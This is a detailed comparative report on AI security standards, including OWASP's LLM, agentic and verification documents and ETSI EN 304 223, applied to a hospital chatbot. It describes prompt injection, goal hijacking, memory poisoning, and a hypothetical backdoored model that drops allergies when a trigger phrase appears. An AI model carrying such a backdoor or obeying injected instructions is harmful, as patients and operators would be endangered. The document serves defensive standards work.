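| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or software package from outside is unsafe |
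| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone has tampered with the data or the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Unlimited use lets attackers run up costs, overload the service or copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | People or programs act on a convincing but false answer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Outsiders learn instructions and tool descriptions meant only for the model |
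| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The index a model searches for documents leaks or has been poisoned |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

The eighth entry, called system prompt leakage in 2025, has a new name that also covers tool descriptions and internal policies. A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this material, and therefore to keep passwords out of it. The ninth entry covers documents that an assistant looks up while answering. SC Media notes that when several customers share one index of these documents, an attacker may be able to infer what is in another customer's documents even if the login system works properly.

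OWASP's codes can change meaning between editions, so citing one without a year is ambiguous. SP 800-218A refers to LLM03, which meant training data poisoning in the 2023 edition. LLM03 became supply chain in the 2025 edition and is now excessive agency. A contract that requires a supplier to "address LLM03" could mean any of the three. Checking OWASP's website may not show which edition is the latest. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese forum for programmers, reports that on 12 August the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the new one was available elsewhere on the site.

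### What the list tells developers to do

OWASP's main advice in the new edition, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the rest of the system so that fooling the model does little harm.

Prompt injection has proved harder to prevent than SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the commands and the user's data to the database separately. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, told ReversingLabs, a company that sells software supply-chain security, that prompt injection once looked like something careful developers could mostly avoid too. But language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo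 notes in the same article, so every defence makes an attack less likely without ruling it out.

For the hospital's triage chatbot, this means limiting what it can access, so that a successful injection exposes only the logged-in patient's record and not the whole database. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, lists the measures Wilson recommends: tools that can read but not change data, requests made under the user's own identity, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Eric reviewed the advice for all ten entries and found that six recommend much the same measures. The exceptions were supply chain and poisoning, where the damage happens before anyone sends a request, and consumption and misinformation, where permissions are mostly irrelevant.

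Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with limiting agents. He told ReversingLabs that restricting a system also makes it less able to find and repair its own faults, and that fast detection and correction would do more good than another approval step. His argument is reasonable for mistakes that can be undone, but much weaker for those that can't, such as a chatbot emailing a patient's records to a stranger.

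### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected reports of 7,714 incidents. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the reports came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and that the project built programs to sort them into categories. Invicti, citing OWASP's document, reports that 6,639 of the incidents (86%) had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

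OWASP's leaders said they gave the incident data a low weight because one noisy year should not override what hundreds of practitioners believe. They wanted incidents to move an entry only where the data differed widely from those beliefs.

The rankings by votes and by incidents matched on sensitive information disclosure, and broadly matched on excessive agency. They differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom by votes and near the top by incidents. Misinformation rose two places, to seventh. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

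Averaging the ranks, even with weights, probably wouldn't have kept prompt injection first. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, which gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it ranked second in both, would have scored 2 and come first. OWASP must have combined something more detailed than ranks, such as the number of votes for each risk, or adjusted the result by judgement.

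### What reported incidents can and cannot show

OWASP, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, explains the low number of prompt injections by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true, but the number would also be low if companies rarely reported injections or if injections did little damage. Invicti goes further and writes that low counts mean the defences are working, which cannot be inferred from the counts alone.

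The sorting could also have lowered the number for prompt injection. Suppose an AI assistant reads an email containing hidden instructions and forwards a customer list to the attacker. The cause is prompt injection, the assistant had too much freedom, and the result is a leak of sensitive information. If a classifier goes by the most visible result, the incident counts toward the second entry on the list instead of prompt injection. Counting causes and effects as competing categories will tend to favour the effects. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that allows for such chains by sorting the ten risks into ways in, amplifiers (including excessive agency) and final impacts.

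The ranking also depends on the choice of databases. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in a named product that its maker can fix. An attack on one company's internal assistant seldom gets an entry, and an attacker who quietly works out whose records a cancer clinic used leaves nothing to report. A wrong answer is not usually a software flaw either, so misinformation probably ranks high because of the database of AI harms. If so, its rank depends heavily on OWASP's decision to include that database.

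Collections of "incidents" can also include entries that had no victim. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset separate from OWASP's, covers real breaches, software flaws, laboratory demonstrations and testers' findings, and has an entry for each test in a popular scanning tool. Each type is useful, but a total that mixes them is a poor measure of how often people are harmed.

Counts of this kind can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many systems were running or how many attacks failed. The incidents are better evidence that a failure occurs in practice and that experts have been neglecting it. Misinformation is a good example, even though its exact place is in doubt. An invented bug report is a nuisance to a programmer who reads it, but it can do serious damage if an agent with access to the live system acts on it.

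A fall in the ranking is weak evidence that a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling dropped from fifth to last, but its scope grew to include programs that automatically load web links in a model's answer, which attackers can use to steal data. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the category fell because other risks became more urgent. Developers whose products display model output in a browser should still treat improper output handling as a priority.

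### The AI Exchange

The AI Exchange is a guide that volunteers revise continuously, with no editions and no ranking. OWASP's home page for the guide gave its length as 384 pages in November 2026. The downloadable version from 2025 had "over 200 pages" and covers generative AI, conventional predictive models and even rule-based systems.

It groups threats by attack surface, meaning the place where an attacker gets in. Some threats come through the model's inputs, some through the development environment, and others through the running system, as with any other software. Each threat has its own controls, and a separate chapter covers controls that help against many threats. An engineer who knows where a system is exposed can therefore go straight to the relevant chapter.

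OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* gives more specific advice than the Top 10 lists. To detect tampering with weights, it recommends recording a digital fingerprint of the approved weights after training, then checking the weights against it before deployment and at every update. This detects a file swapped later, but not a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned data, because the approved weights already contain the backdoor. For the material that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training, such as human feedback and reward functions, the chapter recommends that different people write, review and deploy each change. This partly fills the gap on insiders in ISO/IEC 27090, since one engineer can no longer make a harmful change alone.

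Volunteers can quickly add new advice to OWASP's documents through small contributions. According to the contributor list on OWASP's page, one volunteer contributed a method for staging irreversible agent actions before they take effect, and another contributed an example based on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. An ISO committee could add either only when it next revised its standard.

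No one can test a product against the whole Exchange, and no one is meant to. In OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*, Dimitri van Zantvliet, director of cybersecurity at Dutch Railways, praises its approach for not burdening engineers with "irrelevant checklists". Each organisation picks the controls that match its risks, so, as with SP 800-218A, a claim to follow the Exchange means little by itself. The home page also advertises the "first and only AI security certification". A customer shown such a certificate should ask whether it covers a person's knowledge or a product, and who did the assessment.

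### Links to the formal standards bodies

The Exchange gives OWASP influence over documents that do have formal status. OWASP contributes text to ISO/IEC and to the European standards work through official partnerships. Much of the connection is through Rob van der Veer, who founded and leads the Exchange and worked on ISO/IEC 5338 and 27090. According to OWASP's older page for the project, he was also working on security requirements for the EU AI Act at CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, and the Exchange was also meant as input to ISO/IEC 27091.

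In the summer of 2026, volunteers also reviewed the European draft, prEN 18282. Seventeen of the 83 contributors are credited with this review, including employees of OpenAI, BNP Paribas and UBS. Such companies have an interest in what the final standard requires because they may have to follow it. They also know how AI systems run in practice, which is why formal committees draw on company experts too.

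OWASP itself says that the Exchange "shaped" ISO/IEC 27090, which is plausible because van der Veer took part in both. This overlap also makes agreement between the two documents weak evidence that either is right, since a control that appears in both may come from the same people.

### The AI Security Verification Standard

Of the OWASP documents, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) comes closest to a standard in the strict sense. The current version, 1.0, has 191 requirements in twelve chapters and is modeled on OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard for web applications. A tester must be able to confirm each requirement by testing, inspection or audit, and the preface in OWASP's pre-release text rules out "subjective or aspirational guidance".

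The AISVS chapters run from training data to monitoring, and include the supply chain, access control, the databases a model fetches documents from, and agents. AISVS therefore covers the operation of a system, which SP 800-218A mostly leaves out. AISVS deliberately omits governance and risk assessment methods, and OWASP's project page refers readers to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for these.

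Every requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI systems, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make decisions with serious consequences, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in production. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other likely targets of sophisticated attackers. The hospital's triage chatbot needs at least Level 2 because it handles patient data. The hospital should ask for Level 3 if it relies on the chatbot to spot emergencies.

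OWASP gives requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 as an example: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The credentials are the digital keys an agent uses to identify itself to other systems, and rotating them means replacing them regularly, so that a stolen key soon stops working. A tester can ask for the schedule, check when the current keys were issued, and try to log in with an old one. The test gives a pass or a fail, and a second tester should get the same result.

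But the requirement doesn't limit the time between key replacements. A supplier that replaces its keys every five years has a defined schedule and passes, though a thief could use a stolen key for years. A customer who cares about this should add a maximum interval to the contract.

OWASP's testing wiki covers all 191 requirements. It gives the threat behind each one, the steps and evidence for checking it, and notes on immature tools and unsolved research problems. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Mark Beard, a consultant at the assurance company LRQA, calls AISVS "practical, testable and vendor-neutral". AISVS is clearly testable, though assurance companies have a commercial reason to welcome anything they can test against.

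OWASP has locked the text of version 1.0 and is preparing 1.01. Numbers may change between versions, so OWASP asks people to put the version before the code, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. This is better practice than OWASP has followed for the codes in its LLM list.

### The documents on agents

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions, which changes what an attacker can gain by compromising it. OWASP released its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications, labelled 2026, on 9 December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* lists its main risks as goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. In goal hijacking, an attacker changes the agent's goal. In memory poisoning, an attacker puts false information in the notes an agent keeps between sessions, so that it misleads the agent long after the attack.

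The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agent list treats it as a system that takes actions. Developers of a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours need just the LLM list. If the chatbot also books appointments and sends messages, they need both. Both lists are meant to raise awareness.

The companion material in OWASP's December 2025 release includes a guide to threats and mitigations, practical advice on building agents securely, and FinBot, a simulated financial application that people can practise attacking. In June 2026 OWASP added a framework for judging how mature an organisation's agent security is.

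The Agent Control Standard was donated to the GenAI Security Project in September 2026, so it began outside OWASP's usual process. OWASP describes it as extending the existing guidance "toward practical runtime enforcement", which means controlling an agent while it works. For example, software between the appointment-booking agent and the hospital's systems might let the agent move one appointment but not cancel a whole day's list. Such controls fit the advice to contain a model that someone has fooled. Being called a standard does not by itself give a customer anything to check, so a contract that cites it should say which controls the supplier must have and how to test them.

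### Which of them can serve as a standard?

| Document | Current version | Best use | Can a tester check a product against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Draft 0.3, 2023 | Introduction to attacks on predictive models | No |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 | Deciding which risks to discuss first | No |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 | The same, for agents | No |
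| AI Exchange | Continuously revised | Choosing controls | Only against controls chosen in advance |
| AISVS | 1.0 | Testing, audits and contracts | Yes, requirement by requirement |
| Agent Control Standard | Donated September 2026 | Limiting agents while they run | Only where the contract names the controls |

Free access is an important advantage because the hospital, its supplier and an outside tester can all read the exact wording of an AISVS requirement before they sign anything, while each would have to buy ISO/IEC 27090. OWASP also works quickly, publishing three editions of the LLM list in about the time that ISO/IEC 27090 spent in drafting. However, this speed makes its documents less stable, as the changing codes show, and a project can also stall, as the machine-learning list did.

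Open authorship brings in people who attack and defend these systems professionally, but it leaves no one clearly accountable for the result. A few project leaders decide what goes in, and contributors may represent only themselves. As safeguards, OWASP tells contributors to the Exchange not to promote commercial products, to disclose their links to any tool they cite, and to state how they used AI in writing.

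Commercial interests are a more obvious concern. The September press release announced four new corporate sponsors of the GenAI Security Project, with F5 and WitnessAI at the gold level and Evoke Security and Mondoo at the silver level. It also included praise for the Agent Control Standard from WitnessAI's chief executive. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises reading his views with both roles in mind. The rise of excessive agency suits companies that sell controls for agents.

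There is no sign that sponsors influenced the ranking, and the incidents supported that rise too. A team can also apply the main remedies, such as removing tools an agent doesn't need and narrowing its permissions, without buying anything. Sponsors' interests are more likely to show in the emphasis on new products, and OWASP's directory of AI security products warrants the most caution.

The lack of formal approval matters less in a contract than in law. A hospital, for example, can require its supplier to meet every Level 1 and Level 2 requirement of AISVS 1.0 and have an independent tester confirm this before each major release. The contract then binds the supplier even if no national body has voted on the text. But no accredited scheme covers this testing, so the hospital has to judge the tester's competence itself. A European regulator also doesn't have to accept the result as proof of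 compliance with the AI Act, which gives that kind of legal effect to harmonised standards.

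## What does the ETSI baseline for AI security require?

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published as European Standard EN 304 223, is 16 pages long and free to download. Its 72 numbered provisions fall under 13 principles, which range from staff training to the disposal of old models. The word "shall" appears in 49 of the provisions, so an organisation can claim conformity with the standard. Most of the wording comes from a British code of practice.

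### From joint guidelines to a European Standard

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The guidelines gave advice on design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, mainly to companies that provide AI systems, including those that build on a model someone else hosts. Nineteen international partners endorsed the guidelines, but they contained no requirements that a company could conform to.

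The UK government then drafted a code and asked for comments between May and August 2024. According to its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. People who answer a consultation on AI security probably care about it more than most companies do. After the consultation, the government added a principle on the end of a system's life and two new roles, data custodians and affected entities. It published the final Code on 31 January 2025. The Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" and "should" the way standards bodies do because the government intended to submit it to ETSI.

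ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. This took only about three months, compared with four years for ISO/IEC 27090, because the provisions already existed and ETSI kept them almost word for word. It dropped the Code's instruction to consult the British data protection regulator's guidance and added notes on how the roles relate to those in the EU AI Act. The European Standard still contains traces of the Code, such as the explanation that the end-user role exists because "the voluntary Code has placed expectations" on the other parties.

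The move from specification to European Standard in December 2025 changed the document's status far more than its content. National standards organisations voted on EN 304 223 in a procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. They then had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025. Its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

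One small change between the April specification and the European Standard does affect claims of conformity. The specification listed 21 other documents as "necessary" for applying it, including ISO/IEC 27001, an Amazon white paper and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A hospital would probably struggle to apply OpenAI's framework. The European Standard lists the same documents only as useful reading.

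Britain had promised to update its own Code to mirror the ETSI text. In January 2026 the trade association techUK still expected the update "soon" (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). In May 2026 the official page, the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still showed no revision since publication. The delay matters little because the provisions of the Code and EN 304 223 are nearly identical. However, the British Code is an addendum to a separate code for ordinary software, and EN 304 223 is not paired with one, so a company that follows only EN 304 223 needs another source for the rest of its software security.

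### Five roles

ETSI assigns most provisions to one or more of five groups. For the hospital's triage chatbot they might work out like this:

| Role | Definition | In the hospital's case | Typical duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Creates or adapts a model or system | The chatbot's supplier and the maker of the language model | Document training data, publish hashes, provide patches |
| System operator | Deploys a system or maintains it | The hospital | Test before use, keep logs, inform users |
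| Data custodian | Controls permissions for data and its integrity | The hospital's records department | Check that the system's use suits the sensitivity of the data |
| End-user | Uses the system, at work or as a consumer | Nurses and patients | Protect sensitive data |
| Affected entity | Is affected without necessarily using the system | A patient who waits longer because the chatbot ranked someone else as more urgent | None |

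An organisation can have several roles at once. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, it becomes a developer too. If the supplier runs the chatbot for the hospital under contract, both are system operators. EN 304 223 does not divide the work between them, so they have to divide it in their contract.

Several provisions require information to be passed down this chain. A developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve has to tell the system operator, who has to tell the end-users. Nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so the supplier would have to tell the hospital about that threat, and the hospital would have to tell its nurses and patients. The hospital also has to test the chatbot before deployment "with support from Developers", but the baseline only recommends that the supplier share its own test findings, so a supplier could withhold its most useful results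 and still meet every "shall" provision.

Some of the roles are also loosely drafted. ETSI lists data custodians among those mainly responsible for the supply chain, but none of the six provisions on that subject mentions them. It defines affected entities as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. This presumably means those affected indirectly, but read literally it covers almost everyone. Affected entities appear in only one provision, which recommends that developers and operators support them during and after a security incident.

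### The 13 principles

| Phase | Principle | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
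| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
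| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **49** | **23** |

Four of the 49 also contain the word "should". Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* calls all 72 "trackable principles", which makes them sound more alike than they are.

OWASP's influence is also visible in the ETSI baseline. ETSI lists further reading at the start of most of its 13 principles, and OWASP's AI Exchange appears under ten of them, more often than any other document.

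### Secure design

Principle 1 requires an organisation to include AI in its security training, fit the training to each person's job, and keep all staff aware of current threats. The hospital's receptionists, for example, would need to know roughly what prompt injection is.

Principle 2 requires anyone deciding whether to create an AI system to first document the problem it should solve and the security risks it would bring. This at least raises the question of whether to use AI at all, on which ISO/IEC 27090 offers little help. Under the same principle, provision 5.1.2-6 requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems be "only provided as required for functionality" and that the organisation assess their risks. This turns OWASP's advice on excessive agency into a requirement. For example, a hospital chatbot that books appointments needs access to the calendar but not to prescriptions,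 so an attacker who hijacks it can cancel a visit but can't change a dose. The protection depends on how broadly the supplier describes the product's function. A supplier that sells a "complete care assistant" can justify almost any permission, so the hospital should agree a list of functions first.

Principle 3 requires threat modelling and risk management, repeated whenever someone adds or changes a setting. It also covers risks from unneeded functions. If a chatbot handles only text but its language model can also read pictures, the developer has to manage the extra risks, such as hidden instructions in a picture, for instance by switching image input off.

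Principle 4 has only one requirement. If an organisation relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, it has to build and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. For example, if a nurse is supposed to approve every urgent referral, the software could hold each referral until she does.

### Secure development

Principles 5 and 6 mostly apply ordinary security measures to AI, with an inventory of assets, access controls, a tested incident plan and a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. A developer that offers customers access to its model over the internet also has to protect it against attacks through that channel, and ETSI gives the example of limiting how fast customers can send queries. Training data that isn't based on public sources is allowed only in training and development environments. For confidential model weights, ETSI asks only for "proportionate protections",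 not the separate storage or encryption that SP 800-218A recommends.

Every provision in Principle 7 is a requirement. A system operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, add controls to reduce the risk, and share the documentation with end-users. This gives the operator of a patient chatbot, for example, a good incentive to find a better model, because it would otherwise have to tell patients that the model is poorly documented and explain why it was chosen.

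Provision 5.2.3-3 requires organisations that build on other people's models to "re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using", even if the original developer has published good results. The file they downloaded might differ from the one the developer tested, or the developer might have tested the model in English when a hospital using it has patients who write in Polish. A small company can't repeat everything a large laboratory did, because some tests are private and others cost too much. ETSI does not specify which evaluations to run or which results should rule a model out, so a company could run one cheap test and claim to have complied.

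Provision 5.2.4-1.2, under Principle 8 on records, begins "Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" and applies to components that others receive. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, so the hospital's supplier can hash the model it downloaded and compare the result with the published hash. But if the developer publishes the hash on the same website as the model, an attacker who takes over the site can replace both. A digital signature would prevent this unless the attacker also had the developer's signing key. SP 800-218A mentions signatures as an alternative, while EN 304 223 requires only hashes.

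ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where the data came from. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as a web page's address, and "the date/time the data was obtained". The date matters because web pages change. Suppose an attacker buys an expired medical website in March and fills it with false advice on drug doses. A developer who copied the site in April would have the false advice in its training data, but one who copied it in January would not. Without dates, neither can tell whether its copy is affected, and both may face an expensive retraining.

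### Deployment, maintenance and end of life

Once a system is in use, the operator has most of the duties. The hospital has to tell users how it will use and store their data, including any use for retraining, and explain the chatbot's limitations and likely failures. It also has to announce model changes in advance. Developers have to provide security patches "where possible" and have a plan for cases where they can't. Such cases are common with AI because fixing a weakness in a model may require retraining it.

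The British government added Principle 13 after its consultation, and it is the only part of the standard about disposal. When an organisation retires a model or system, provision 5.5.1-2 requires it to involve the data custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". The provision doesn't mention the weights, even though an attacker who finds an old model on a forgotten server may still be able to work out whose records a cancer clinic used to train it. A careful organisation will count the weights as "applicable data" and delete them, along with backups.

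Provision 5.5.1-1 is even odder, because it requires an organisation that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model or its training data to dispose of those assets securely. This makes sense for a company that sells a model and should delete its own copies, but not for two hospitals that want to own a model jointly, since the first would have to destroy its copy to share it.

### What the standard only recommends

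In the maintenance phase, recommendations outnumber requirements five to three. The hospital must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing those logs for attacks. Unread logs can still help investigators afterwards, but they won't alert anyone while an attacker is copying patient records.

Testing has a similar gap. Developers have to test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment, but these measures are optional:

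- using independent security testers with skills relevant to AI
- checking whether a model's outputs let users reconstruct the model or its training data
- checking whether users can gain "unintended influence over the system", which would include many prompt injections
- treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests

The last of these is less optional than it looks, because developers have to test the models they release, including updated ones. No similar requirement covers independent testing, so a supplier can have its own programmers test the chatbot they wrote and still conform. ETSI probably kept independent testing as a recommendation because the standard also applies to charities and small firms, for which outside testers are expensive. For a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency, the hospital should make independent testing a condition of the contract.

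The baseline also recommends being able to restore a "known good state" after an attack and designing systems so that people can oversee them. Threat modelling is compulsory, but it does not have to cover data poisoning, model inversion or membership inference.

ETSI's accompanying *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) says organisations are expected to follow these recommendations unless they are inappropriate, for instance because of the type of model. A supplier that skipped independent testing only to save money would struggle to argue that the recommendation was inappropriate.

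### The guide, TR 104 128

The guide dates from May 2025 and is 74 pages long, more than four times the length of the standard. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos and a co-leader of OWASP's LLM list, wrote the original for the British government. ETSI's version explains the threat behind each provision and gives examples of suitable measures. It refers to the April 2025 specification, but the European Standard has the same provisions.

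The examples cover four kinds of project: a chatbot that uses another company's language model, a fraud detection system, a company that builds and sells a large model, and a small organisation that works with an openly available one. One of the chatbots gives health advice and schedules appointments for a hospital. For the provision on security training, the guide suggests that the chatbot's staff learn about false answers and over-reliance on the system from OWASP's LLM list. For the bank's fraud detector, which SP 800-218A leaves out, it suggests that the team learn about poisoning, evasion and model extraction from the AI Exchange.

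The guide clarifies some vague words. "Regularly", for example, can mean anything from continuously or daily where the risk is high to once a year where it is low. The guide also defines prompt injection and agentic systems, terms that never appear in the standard's provisions (though the introduction mentions indirect prompt injection). All its measures are examples, and an organisation can meet a provision in other ways. How to verify conformity is explicitly out of scope.

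### TS 104 216 and the problem of checking

A separate document, TS 104 216, covers conformance assessment for EN 304 223. The standard refers to it in the present tense, as guidance on how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions, but techUK described it in January 2026 as "currently in development". A customer should check that ETSI has published TS 104 216 before citing it in a contract.

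In January, ETSI (2026) released a different specification, TS 104 008, which sets out a method for automated, ongoing checks on AI systems that change through updates and retraining. It covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. It could help with a chatbot that changes every month, but someone would first have to decide what to measure for each provision of EN 304 223.

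Are the provisions themselves too general to audit? It depends on the provision:

| Provision | What an auditor can check | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2, hashes | Whether they exist and match the files | How the developer protects them |
| 5.2.2-4, vulnerability disclosure policy | Whether the organisation has published one | How fast it must respond to reports |
| 5.2.2-2, attacks through a model's interface | Whether there are controls, such as a limit on queries | How strict they must be |
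| 5.2.3-3, re-running evaluations | Whether the organisation ran any | Which ones, and what counts as a bad result |
| 5.2.1-4.2, confidential weights | Which protections exist | What is "proportionate" |
| 5.1.2-2, withstanding attacks | Whether the organisation designed and tested for attacks | Which attacks, and how often the system may fail |

An auditor can quickly check the first two requirements, but the last is harder to judge. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No current language model does this reliably, so every chatbot would fail if the requirement were read literally. Auditors would have to accept a reasonable effort instead, and they could easily disagree about what is reasonable. ETSI warns in provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with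 controls in place. That warning is hard to reconcile with its press release (ETSI, 2026), in which the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, promises organisations "full confidence" in secure AI systems.

Auditors could assess compliance with EN 304 223, despite its general wording, by checking how each operator manages its risks. They have certified companies this way for years against ISO/IEC 27001, which is also general. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 of EN 304 223 seems to be written for this approach, since it lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls. The wording also has to suit both a small charity's chatbot and a company that sells a large language model, and a fixed limit on queries that suited one would be unsuitable for the other.

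Auditors of EN 304 223 don't yet have the accredited certification bodies or the long practice in interpreting requirements that auditors of ISO/IEC 27001 have, and some errors in the text will make their work harder. Provision 5.2.1-4 refers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause is about the supply chain and gives none. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 refers to clause 5.2.2 for rules on open source, which aren't there either. Neither reference is in the British Code. ETSI introduced both in the April specification and left them in the European Standard.

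A claim to conform to EN 304 223 is therefore more useful to a customer than a claim to follow guidance such as SP 800-218A, because the customer can ask for evidence on each of the 49 "shall" provisions. The hospital should ask its supplier for a list of that evidence, provision by provision, with the reason for each recommendation the supplier left out. For vague provisions, it should set its own pass criteria, such as which prompt injection tests the chatbot must undergo and how many successful attacks would mean it fails.

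## How do these documents differ when applied to the same system?

Suppose a hospital group builds its own AI assistant. It downloads an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can copy and run) from a public repository. It then fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on 40,000 of the group's own discharge letters so that it learns how the hospital's doctors write. Finally, it connects the model to the patient records and the booking system, so a doctor can ask the assistant to summarize a patient's history and book the follow-up visit.

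The hospital has most of the duties because it does the work itself. Under ETSI's EN 304 223, it is both developer and system operator. SP 800-218A covers fine-tuning the model and connecting it to other software, but not the daily running of the assistant. ISO/IEC 27090 and the OWASP documents cover all three. The only other party is the company that trained the original model, and its only agreement with the hospital is a licence.

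### A doctored model or poisoned letters

An attacker could corrupt the assistant before any doctor uses it. They could upload an altered copy of the model under a name that resembles the real one. The copy would work normally, except that it would leave out the patient's allergies whenever a record contains a certain phrase. Someone with access to the training folder could also add a few hundred invented discharge letters in which a dangerous combination of drugs appears as routine treatment.

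| Document | For the downloaded model | For the discharge letters | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | PW.4.4: verify its integrity, origin and security, then scan and test it. PW.7.2: scan for backdoors | PW.3.1: look for signs of poisoning. PW.3.2: track where data came from. PS.1.2: guard the data against changes | A method for finding backdoors |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Clause 6, on model poisoning | Clause 6, on data poisoning | Much about staff or accidents |
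| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | LLM04:2026, supply chain | LLM05:2026, data and model poisoning | Anything a tester can pass or fail |
| OWASP AI Exchange, 2025 edition | 3.1.3, supply-chain model poisoning | 3.1.1, data poisoning | A minimum set of controls |
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | Chapter on the supply chain | Chapter on training data | Governance and risk assessment |
| EN 304 223 | 5.1.2-4: assess the risks of outside components. 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations | 5.2.1-4: protect sensitive data. 5.2.1-4.1: check and clean data | An explicit duty to compare hashes |

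SP 800-218A is the most useful of these documents for the download, but the check in PW.4.4 is harder than it sounds. Comparing the file's hash with the one on the download page shows the hospital only that the file arrived intact, because an impostor's page can list the hash of its own doctored file. ETSI requires model makers to publish hashes, but none of its provisions expressly requires the hospital to compare them. The closest is 5.2.1-2, which calls for tools to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure" assets.

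Re-running evaluations under 5.2.3-3 would reveal if a model had become worse at summarising in general, but probably not that it had a backdoor, because the hospital's test records are unlikely to contain the attacker's phrase.

The hospital is in a better position with the letters because its own doctors wrote them, so each one should match an entry in the patient records with an author and a date. A short script could compare the training folder with the records and list every letter without a match. This is the kind of integrity check PW.3.1.R1 recommends, and here it would probably find more than the anomaly detection and noise reduction in PW.3.1.R2. It would miss false letters that someone had planted in the patient records.

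EN 304 223 fits these letters awkwardly. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document where training data came from, but only if they took it from public sources. The letters fall instead under 5.1.2-3, which requires an audit trail that covers datasets, and 5.2.4-1.1, which recommends documenting the sources of fine-tuning data. Provision 5.2.2-3 also says that training data that isn't based on public data "shall only be present" in training and development environments. But the discharge letters are part of the live patient records, which the assistant has to read. The sensible interpretation is that the provision covers only the copies made for training, and the hospital should document this interpretation before an assessor asks.

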